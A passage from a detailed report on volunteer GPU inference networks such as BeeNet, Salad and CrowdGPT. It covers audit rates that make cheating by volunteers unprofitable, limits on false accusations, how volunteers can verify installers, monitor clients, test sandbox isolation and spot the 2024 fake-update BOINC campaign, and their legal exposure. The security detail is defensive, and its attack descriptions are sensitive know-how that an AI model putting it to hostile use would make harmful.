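The cost of checking is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues put it at about 1% of the cost of inference, but in their own timings checking took 3.5% of each request's total time. Even that figure leaves out some of the work, because several checkers run at once. The blockchain fees are $0.0032 per job. At BeeNet's prices, a volunteer would earn about $0.000007 for the 128-token answer used in the timing test, so the fees would be roughly 450 times the volunteer's pay. A network that paid volunteers at those rates could check only a small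 sample of its jobs this way, unless it combined many checks into one transaction.

VeriLLM is also supposed to keep devices from knowing whether they are doing a paid job or a check, so that they can't cheat selectively. But the prototype sends the two kinds of request to separate addresses, `/infer` and `/verify`, which would let a device tell them apart.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Lin and Zhang don't try to check every answer. In the Open Inference Market, the design that BeeNet partly follows, the network holds back each volunteer's recent earnings and confiscates them if an audit finds cheating. Cheating does not pay if, for every job,

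*p* · *d* · (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the network audits the job | To be calculated |
| *d* | Chance that an audit of a dishonest job detects the cheating | 0.9 |
| *B* | Deposit the volunteer paid on joining | 0 |
| *E* | Earnings the network has not yet released | Seven days' pay |
| *g* | What the volunteer gains by cheating on the job | The pay for one job |

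The left side is the average loss from cheating once: the chance of getting caught multiplied by everything the volunteer would lose.

Suppose a volunteer earns *r* per job, completes *λ* jobs a day and waits *W* days for payment. The unpaid earnings are then *E* = *r* · *λ* · *W*. Lin and Zhang write the gain from cheating as *g* = *γ* · *r*, where *γ* is the gain as a share of the pay. With no deposit, the rule becomes

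*p* ≥ *γ* / (*d* · *λ* · *W*).

Multiplying by the number of jobs a day gives the number of audits a day:

*p* · *λ* ≥ *γ* / (*d* · *W*) = 1 / (0.9 × 7) ≈ 0.16.

A safety factor of 2 raises this to about 0.32 repeated jobs a day for each volunteer, or roughly one every three days. This rate doesn't depend on how many jobs a volunteer runs each day, because a busier volunteer has more chances to cheat but also more unpaid earnings to lose. If a volunteer runs 2,000 jobs a day, the network needs to repeat only one in 6,300.

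New volunteers have little to lose, so the network audits them more heavily. It always checks the first job and requires a deposit of about a ninth of one payment. A newcomer who does 2,000 jobs a day would go through roughly 20 audits before building up a full week of unpaid earnings. These measures also discourage cheats from rejoining under new names.

The volunteer must not know in advance which jobs the network will audit. After logging a job's receipt, the network hashes it together with a random number that becomes public only later. It audits the job if the hash, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below *p*. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so the coordinator can't secretly choose which jobs to audit.

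BeeNet holds back earnings for seven days, and its operator audits jobs by running them again. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests, all of which succeeded. They turned off random sampling for 16 of these, and the answers matched word for word within each of the two models tested. But all the requests appear to have gone to RTX 4090 cards, so the test does not show how well BeeNet could judge answers from mixed hardware. Lin and Zhang could not inspect BeeNet's internal systems or measure how often it catches cheats.

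### The limit on false accusations

Audits also punish honest volunteers by mistake. Let *f* be the chance that an audit wrongly identifies an honest job as cheating, and *ε* the largest share of income that an honest volunteer will accept losing this way. The average loss per job is *p* · *f* · *E*, so the volunteer will stay only if

*p* ≤ *ε* · *r* / (*f* · *E*).

Deterring cheats requires *p* ≥ *γ* · *r* / (*d* · *E*). An audit rate can meet both conditions only if

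*f* / *d* ≤ *ε* / *γ*.

Holding back earnings for longer doesn't help. It allows fewer audits, but each false accusation costs more.

If volunteers will accept losing 1% of their income, and the other values stay the same, no more than 0.9% of audits of honest jobs can end in a false accusation. VeriLLM's rate is 1.9%, twice that. At 0.32 audits a day, false accusations would cost an honest volunteer a week's pay about twice a year, or about 4% of their income. Appeals and human review could reduce this loss, but they cost money, and the sums involved are small.

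### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that volunteers care only about their average profit and that cheating never gains more than the payment for the job. Lin and Zhang defend the second assumption by arguing that if honest work is profitable, cheating must save less than the job pays. But by their figures, a card that serves one request at a time uses electricity that costs about 1.4 times the pay, and a volunteer who faked the answers would save nearly all of it. The network would then need 0.44 audits a day instead of 0.32, and the limit on false accusations would fall from 0.9% to about 0.65%. A volunteer who could sell the prompts might gain much more, which is one reason Lin and Zhang would keep sensitive jobs off strangers' machines.

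Volunteers also have to trust whoever holds their money. BeeNet's operator runs the audits and controls the payments, so it could invent a violation and keep a volunteer's earnings for the week. Public random selection shows that the operator audited the right jobs, but not that it judged them fairly. Lin and Zhang want independent auditors to eventually take over the audits.

Those auditors could collude with volunteers. If half of all audits went to a cheat's accomplices, the chance of detection would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. The network would need twice as many audits, and the limit on false accusations would halve.

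Penalties that take only part of a cheat's deposit can also become too small to deter further cheating, a problem studied in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026). If each penalty takes 20% of what remains, a cheat has about a third of the original deposit left after five penalties, but still saves just as much on every job. Shang and colleagues calculate that constant cheating under VeriLLM could earn 2.6% to 3.9% more than honest work. Taking the whole deposit removes this advantage, which favours Lin and Zhang's rule of confiscating everything, though they have not fully analysed how it works over repeated rounds.

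### Attackers who don't care about the pay

The rule does little to deter someone who wants to cause harm. With the safety factor of 2, the average penalty for altering one answer is only twice the pay for one job, or about a hundredth of a cent for a 1,000-token answer at BeeNet's prices. Anyone who values the damage more than that has no financial reason not to alter the answer. A volunteer who does 2,000 such jobs a day and is caught would lose about 78 cents in unpaid earnings.

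They would also be hard to catch. At one audit per 6,300 jobs and 90% detection, an attacker could alter about 4,850 answers before the chance of getting caught reached 50%. An attacker who changed only answers about bank transfers, for example, might never alter that many. An audit may also come days after the requester has acted on the answer.

A requester with important work therefore needs to check that particular answer before using it. They could send the job to several unrelated volunteers or pay for a full check with a method like Token-DiFR. TOPLOC's fingerprint alone would not be enough, because a device can produce a valid fingerprint for altered text.

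### The volunteer's machine

None of these checks protects the volunteer's machine. They examine what the device sends back, but a malicious prompt, model file or update does its damage on the device. A harmful update could copy the volunteer's tax return, then run the right model correctly and pass every check.

Checking can create new risks for volunteers. In VeriLLM, a volunteer's device may have to process activations from other people's machines to check their work. If malware on a volunteer's computer alters the answers, an audit can't show whether the intruder or the owner did it, so the owner loses their pay.

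## How can volunteers judge what they are running?

A volunteer can check a network's software before installing it, while it runs and after removing it. Most of the checks need only free tools, but each is narrow. For example, a volunteer can confirm which company released a program without learning what the program does.

### Before installing

A volunteer should look for a named company or developer, a contact for reporting security problems and an official download page. Salad warns that copies of its client from other sites may divert a volunteer's earnings or let criminals into the volunteer's account.

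A client's permissions should fit the work it does. An inference client needs the GPU, disk space for models and an outbound connection. It may also need an administrator's password once, to turn on WSL2 or install a background service. It has much less need for a browser extension, an open port on the router or access to the whole disk.

Some clients also need an exception from the antivirus program. According to Salad, some antivirus programs flag its client because it uses WSL and, if the owner has turned on cryptocurrency mining, because it uses mining software that malware also uses. Salad calls these warnings false positives, which is plausible. But a tampered copy could set off the same warning, so volunteers should check the installer before adding an exception.

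Salad's guide to checking the hash uses PowerShell, the Windows command line. For version 0.5.8, the volunteer goes to the download folder, types `Get-FileHash Salad-0.5.8.exe | Format-List` and compares the result with the hash on Salad's GitHub release page. An intruder who controlled Salad's GitHub account could replace both the installer and the hash, so a copy of the hash from another source is useful. Silent Install HQ's *Salad*, an entry in a third-party software catalogue, lists the hash for version 1.7.5. A match would make it unlikely that someone had altered only the volunteer's download.

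The hashing method matters too. *Prerequisite Knowledge*, from the documentation for the Racket programming language, checks an installer with the older SHA-1 method but warns that an attacker can exploit it to pass off a harmful file as safe. To do this, the attacker prepares a harmless file and a harmful one with the same SHA-1 hash. Salad's command uses the stronger SHA-256 by default.

A volunteer can see who signed a Windows installer by right-clicking it and choosing Properties, then Digital Signatures, then Details, as Cisco's *Code signing* explains for one of its own programs. On a Mac, Objective-See's free tool *What's Your Sign?* shows the same information. The signer's name should match the company the volunteer meant to deal with.

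Open source code lets outsiders look for harmful functions, but this protects volunteers only if someone competent has looked. Even then, the company may have built the installer from different code.

### What each kind of evidence proves

A hash or signature concerns the finished file. Developers can also publish evidence of how they made it.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
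| Hash | The file is identical to the one someone else hashed | Who made the file and whether it is safe |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Whether a thief held the key, and what the program does |
| Reproducible build | The program came from the published source code | Whether the source code or the build tools are harmful |
| List of components | Which packages and versions the developers say they used | Whether the list is complete and the packages are safe |
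| Build provenance | Which service built the file, and from which version of the source | Whether the source is safe and the service is honest |
| Signed model | The model's files have not changed since the signer approved them | How the developer trained the model, and how it behaves |

In a reproducible build, several people compile the same source code with the same versions of the tools and get identical files. They compare the hash of their file with that of the official download. If the two match, the company cannot have added extra code while compiling. The hashes often differ because many tools record the build time or the name of the developer's folder in the file. Signing an installer also changes it, so the people checking have to remove the signature first.

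A list of a program's components, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), is most useful when researchers announce a new flaw. After the vLLM project disclosed its tool-call flaw in 2025, a volunteer with such a list could have checked it for version 0.10.0 at once instead of waiting for the network's operators to comment.

Build provenance is a record that the build service signs. Checking for it would have helped against the harmful bittensor-wallet release of March 2026, whose makers had removed the step that attached the record. But this check protects people only if their installer rejects packages that lack the record.

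A model's signature usually covers a list of hashes, one for each file, so it can protect the chat template as well as the weights. Converting or compressing the model creates new files that do not match the original developer's signature, and whoever made them may not have signed them.

### Code that arrives after the check

A signed program can download unsigned code after installation. Suppose a volunteer verifies the signature on a company's installer and runs the program. On its first start, the program downloads `engine.zip`, unpacks an inference engine and runs it. The installer's signature does not cover that engine. If the program doesn't check the engine separately, anyone who controls the download server can replace it, and the installer's signature will still be valid.

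A volunteer can look for this by listing the program files that appeared after the first start and checking the signature on each. If the engine is unsigned, the volunteer is relying on the server as well as on the signature. An unsigned engine isn't necessarily harmful, since many open-source projects don't sign their programs. 1Password, a password manager, avoids the problem by verifying the signatures on its own updates before installing them.

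### While the client runs

Volunteers can record how their computer normally behaves before they install the client, then compare that with how it behaves while the client is running and while it is paused.

Task Manager on Windows and Activity Monitor on a Mac list the programs that are running. On Windows, the volunteer can also check where each program's file is stored and who signed it. Task Manager usually groups programs inside WSL2 under one entry named VmmemWSL, which shows how much memory the Linux system uses but not which programs it is running.

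Microsoft's free Process Monitor records which files a Windows program opens. A client needs to read its own folder and its models, but not the browser's saved passwords.

GPU load should drop soon after the volunteer pauses the client. If it doesn't, another program is using the GPU, or the client is doing work that it doesn't report.

**Connections.** Resource Monitor shows which Windows programs are using the network and which addresses they contact. Traffic from WSL2 may not appear there, so the volunteer may need the router's records or a packet-capture program such as Wireshark. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its destination or the amount of data. If an inference job keeps trying to reach addresses beginning with 192.168, which usually belong to devices on the home network, the volunteer has reason to ask why.

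Volunteers can also learn something from how much data the client uploads. A client that returns 2,000 answers a day, each of 1,000 tokens, sends about 10 MB of text. Sending every token in its own packet could raise this to several hundred MB. Uploads of 10 GB a day would suggest that the client was doing something else, such as relaying other people's traffic or passing activations to other devices.

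Measures that protect requesters also limit what volunteers can inspect. Darkbloom, for example, blocks debuggers, and Salad assures customers that volunteers cannot see the contents of containers on their machines. According to an older Salad FAQ, written when about 11,000 of its GPUs were active each day, the company destroyed a job's Linux environment and blacklisted the machine if the volunteer opened a folder or a command line in that environment. Customers, however, could open a command line in their own running containers. Volunteers who want to keep earning should therefore limit themselves to checks from outside the sandbox.

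### BOINC clients that nobody had agreed to

These checks could also expose software that owners never chose to install. Huntress' *Fake Browser Updates Lead to BOINC Volunteer Computing Software* describes a July 2024 campaign in which criminals secretly installed BOINC. Victims visited a hacked website, which told them to update their browser. The supposed update ran a script that downloaded BOINC, gave it a misleading name and set Windows to start it automatically.

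The copies connected to two servers posing as Rosetta@home, a protein research project. On July 15, the servers listed 8,453 and 1,579 clients, though some computers may have appeared on both lists. Neither server had sent out a job. Arctic Wolf's *Abusing BOINC* describes nearly identical intrusions, but the company stopped them too early to learn what the criminals wanted. Huntress thought they might have planned to sell other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to the computers.

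A valid signature would not have helped here, because the program really was BOINC and the harm came from its settings, which pointed it to a hostile server. BOINC's own code signing would not have helped either, since a client accepts the public key of any project it joins.

An owner would probably not have noticed a noisy fan or a slow computer, because the clients had no work to do. There were other signs:

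- BOINC was in a subfolder of the user's `AppData\Roaming` folder, whereas a normal installation goes in `Program Files`.
- It ran under names such as `SecurityHealthService.exe` and `trustedinstaller.exe`, which belong to parts of Windows. The real ones are in the Windows folder. Some copies were named just `.exe`.
- Task Scheduler, which starts programs automatically, contained entries such as "MoziilaUpdateService" followed by a number. The misspelling of Mozilla is the criminals' own.
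- The file's properties could still give its original name as `BOINC.exe`.

This is a confirmed misuse of volunteer computing software, but the victims were not volunteers and no job escaped from a sandbox. Uninstalling such a copy of BOINC is not enough, because the attackers also installed a remote-control program.

### A harmless test of isolation

Without attacking anything, a volunteer can test a claim that jobs are isolated. The test needs a file, a web page and a job that the volunteer controls.

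1. Create a file named `marker.txt` in the Documents folder. It should contain a random phrase and nothing private.
2. On another home device, such as the laptop at 192.168.1.20, make a new folder containing only a web page with a different phrase. Run `python3 -m http.server 8000` in that folder, which makes the page available to the home network. Do not open a port on the router.
3. From the volunteer's PC, open the file and the page without using the sandbox. If the laptop's own firewall blocks the page now, the test cannot reveal anything about the sandbox.
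4. Start the test job in the same sandbox and with the same settings that the network uses. The job should first write a file in its permitted folder, to show that it works, and then try to open the marker and the page. In WSL2, the marker's path would be something like `/mnt/c/Users/ana/Documents/marker.txt`.
5. Check the requests that the laptop recorded. A request from the job means that its data got through, even if the reply did not.
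6. Stop the web server and delete the marker.

An ordinary Docker Desktop container probably could not open the file but could load the page, because NAT lets it reach other devices in the home. A company could therefore truthfully promise that jobs cannot access the volunteer's files, even though they could still reach the laptop over the network.

Running a suitable test job may be the hardest part. BOINC lets anyone start a project, so a volunteer can create one and attach only their own computer. Salad chooses which PC runs a customer's container, so a volunteer cannot buy a job and send it to their own machine. Salad's customer terms have forbidden probing its systems for weaknesses, so the volunteer should ask the company first. Setting up a similar container at home is easier, but it tests the volunteer's settings instead of Salad's.

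On a network that accepts only prompts, the volunteer could put the page's address in a prompt and see whether the engine fetches the page. This is safe only if the requester can choose which device runs the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may go to another volunteer, whose engine would try to contact whatever has the address 192.168.1.20 on that volunteer's home network.

If the job opens the marker or the page, the barrier has a gap and the volunteer should stop accepting jobs. A pass proves much less, because the job only tried to open one file in the ordinary way, whereas an attacker would exploit a flaw. A computer vulnerable to PwnEscape or Januscape could easily have passed this test. The network test is just as narrow. The job tried one combination of address and port out of about 16.6 million on a typical home network (254 usable addresses, each with 65,535 ports), and it didn't try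 IPv6. The next update may change the settings, so the volunteer should repeat the test from time to time.

### Updates, leftovers and removal

An update can replace the program that the volunteer checked. A volunteer who records the version and hash can tell when this has happened, but refusing updates is rarely practical. According to Salad's *Getting Container Workloads Troubleshooting*, only volunteers with the latest client are considered for the best-paid container jobs.

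Salad's containers also need an up-to-date WSL. Volunteers can check their version with `wsl --version` and update it with `wsl --update`. An old version can make other protections unavailable. For example, Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation limitations* gives WSL 2.6 as the minimum for Docker's extra protection, because it needs a newer Linux kernel.

Removing a network's client may not remove everything it installed. The security company Gen Digital warns that uninstalling the visible part of an app that shares a home's internet connection can leave separately installed components behind. After removing the client, the volunteer should look for leftover background services, scheduled tasks, firewall rules and programs that start with the computer. On Windows, `wsl --list` shows any remaining Linux systems. Running `wsl --unregister` with a system's name deletes that system and all its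 files, so the volunteer should first check that the system belongs to the network.

Volunteers should also remove the antivirus exception, because malware that later copies itself into the same folder may otherwise escape detection. A volunteer who suspects that the client stole something should disconnect the computer, change important passwords from another device and reinstall the operating system, because uninstalling a malicious program does not undo what it did.

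### Salad, Far AI and CrowdGPT

Salad, Far Labs' Far AI and CrowdGPT publish very different amounts of information. The table covers the same questions for all three, using their own descriptions. "Unanswered" means that those descriptions do not settle the question; the project may still have the protection.

| Question | Salad | Far AI | CrowdGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What code does it accept? | Linux containers that customers build | Inference jobs; unanswered whether they can include customers' code | Model weights for training; unanswered whether jobs can include code |
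| Which sandbox does it use? | A container in WSL2; unanswered whether WSL2 can open the Windows drive | An "isolated container"; type unanswered | Unanswered |
| What can a job connect to? | Anything on the internet; unanswered for the home network | Far Labs' own systems; other destinations unanswered | Unanswered |
| Who can change what runs? | Salad can change the client, and customers can change their containers | Unanswered | Unanswered |
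| What can an outsider verify? | The installer's hash | Very little before launch | The starting weights and the published client code |

Salad answers the most questions and accepts the widest range of code. According to Salad's documentation of October 2026, a customer's image can be up to 35 GB compressed, and each running copy can use up to 250 GB of disk space. Customers can change the image at any time, and every copy then restarts with the new version. A volunteer who managed to inspect a job would therefore know little about what the same customer might run the next day.

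Salad does not let containers use privileged mode or access extra devices, though the containers share the GPU with Windows. Salad's *Container Workloads and Your PC* promises that jobs can access only the resources they need and that Salad destroys each environment when the job ends or fails. The main open question is whether Salad has turned off WSL2's default access to the Windows drive.

Network access is Salad's other large gap. Salad's *Networking / Container Gateway* states that customers' programs can make any outbound request from the volunteer's home internet address, and recommends this for collecting data from websites. It mentions no rule against contacting other devices in the home. Customers can also add Tailscale, an encrypted overlay network, to their containers. If a job can reach the volunteer's laptop, the customer might be able to reach it too through the overlay.

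Salad claims SOC 2 Type 1 compliance in its older FAQ. For a Type 1 report, an outside auditor judges whether a company's controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls work over several months. An audit is better evidence than a promise, but it does not let volunteers check the settings on their own PCs.

FAR AI's website promises that jobs run in an isolated container with no access to the volunteer's files, and that work stops as soon as the owner uses the computer. Some part of the client must run outside the container to detect the owner's return. The promise about files may hold for jobs, but volunteers also need to know what the outer part can read and who can update it. Saquella treats missing details about security controls as a warning sign. That is a little harsh for a service that has not opened and is still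 inviting volunteers to join a waiting list, but nobody should install the client before Far Labs provides those details.

CrowdGPT is the easiest to check in one respect, its starting weights. *Crowd-v1*, the description of its first model, explains that these are random numbers generated from the seed 42 with published code. Anyone can run the code again and compare the SHA-256 hash, much as with a reproducible build. This matters because CrowdGPT stores the official hashes beside the weights, where an intruder could change both. The method stops working once volunteers have trained the model, because its weights then depend on everyone's contributions and can't be reproduced from the seed.

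The weights are a plain series of numbers with no place for instructions, so the file avoids the danger of formats such as pickle. A client can also calculate how large the file should be. CrowdGPT's published settings imply the following number of weights:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 151,669 × 1,536 | 232,963,584 |
| 24 layers | 24 × 17,700,864 | 424,820,736 |
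| Final normalisation | 2 × 1,536 | 3,072 |
| Total | | 657,787,392 |

At two bytes each, these numbers need about 1.32 GB. CrowdGPT gives the same total in one place, but elsewhere it gives about 502 million parameters and a file size of about 1.0 GB. The two smaller figures are consistent with each other, so they probably describe an earlier version. The mismatch looks like an editing mistake, not an attack, but a careful client should refuse a file of the wrong size.

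CrowdGPT also publishes its client under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and share the code. Its model description does not explain how the client confines its work or installs updates, so a volunteer would need to read the code or ask someone who can.

### Which precautions help most

The most effective precaution is a spare device that holds nothing private. The next best are a separate network segment, a separate user account and timely software updates, each of which guards against a different risk.

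| Precaution | Personal files after an escape | Other devices in the home | Misuse of the home's internet address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare device | Protected, because they are not there | Not protected | Not prevented |
| Separate network segment | Not protected | Protected, if the router blocks traffic between segments | Not prevented |
| Separate account | Protected, unless the attacker gains an administrator's powers | Not protected | Not prevented |
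| Prompt updates | Protected from known flaws | Protected from known flaws | Not prevented |

The first precaution is to use a spare device, because it still protects the volunteer if every sandbox fails. The volunteer should wipe it, reinstall its operating system and avoid signing in to a browser or email account on it. An old gaming PC is ideal, since buying a new one would use up a lot of the earnings.

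The separate segment keeps a hostile job away from the household's other devices. Many home routers can provide one through a guest network, but on some routers it works only over Wi-Fi, so a PC connected by cable stays on the main network. The web page from the isolation test will show whether the separation works. Saquella goes further and recommends a separate firewall and, where possible, a separate internet connection.

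A separate account is free, but it shares the kernel with the volunteer's own account. It should not have administrator rights, and it must not have access to the volunteer's personal folders. Some clients will not work this way. BOINC's restricted account, for example, conflicts with VirtualBox.

Installing updates promptly ranks last because it doesn't protect against unfixed flaws. Volunteers should still do it first, since it is free and most of the escapes that researchers have demonstrated now have fixes.

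### Who answers for what strangers run

None of these precautions stops a requester from using the volunteer's internet connection for something harmful. The FBI (2026) and Google warn about apps that pay people for their home bandwidth. According to Gen Digital, complaints and police requests go first to the person who pays for the connection, not to the customer who sent the traffic.

This risk applies to Salad's volunteers if they host containers or share bandwidth. In a sales sheet, Salad offers customers the home connections of PC owners who have opted in, with 53,052 machines online in a day. Salad's *Approved Domains* tells customers of its bandwidth service to send traffic only to approved streaming services and test sites, but does not describe a filter that enforces this. Salad warns volunteers that some container jobs may lead websites to block their home IP address for several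 days.

According to Salad's *Workload Preferences*, volunteers can refuse jobs that involve adult content, and Salad automatically blocks such jobs in countries where possessing the material is illegal. The setting for refusing jobs depends on Salad knowing what a customer's container does.

Contracts place most of the responsibility on the customer. Salad's *Terms of Service*, in the version that applied before September 29, 2026, made customers solely responsible for their content and banned unlawful use. Salad could monitor what customers did but had no duty to. Customers also had to cover Salad's costs if their use of the service led to a claim by someone else, but this promise did not protect a volunteer whose IP address appeared in a website's records.

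A contract between Salad and its customer does not stop the police from questioning the volunteer or taking the computer. Saquella warns that homeowners could face subpoenas and forensic examinations, and advises them to get separate insurance and a clear agreement about liability. A volunteer's legal responsibility depends on the country and often on what the volunteer knew. A volunteer who receives a complaint and keeps running the same jobs is in a weaker position than one who had no warning.

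An innocent volunteer may also have trouble proving what happened. Salad destroys each environment after a job, which protects the customer's data but removes evidence from the volunteer's PC. The company's records may then be the only way to connect a suspicious request with a particular customer.

Before joining a network, volunteers should ask how long it keeps records of which job ran on which device, and whether it will provide them in a dispute. They should also check that their internet provider allows this use. Salad revised its terms for volunteers on September 28, 2026, according to its *Terms & Conditions*, so anyone who joined earlier should reread them. Volunteers who log when the client runs, its version, and any messages from the network will have at least some evidence of their own.
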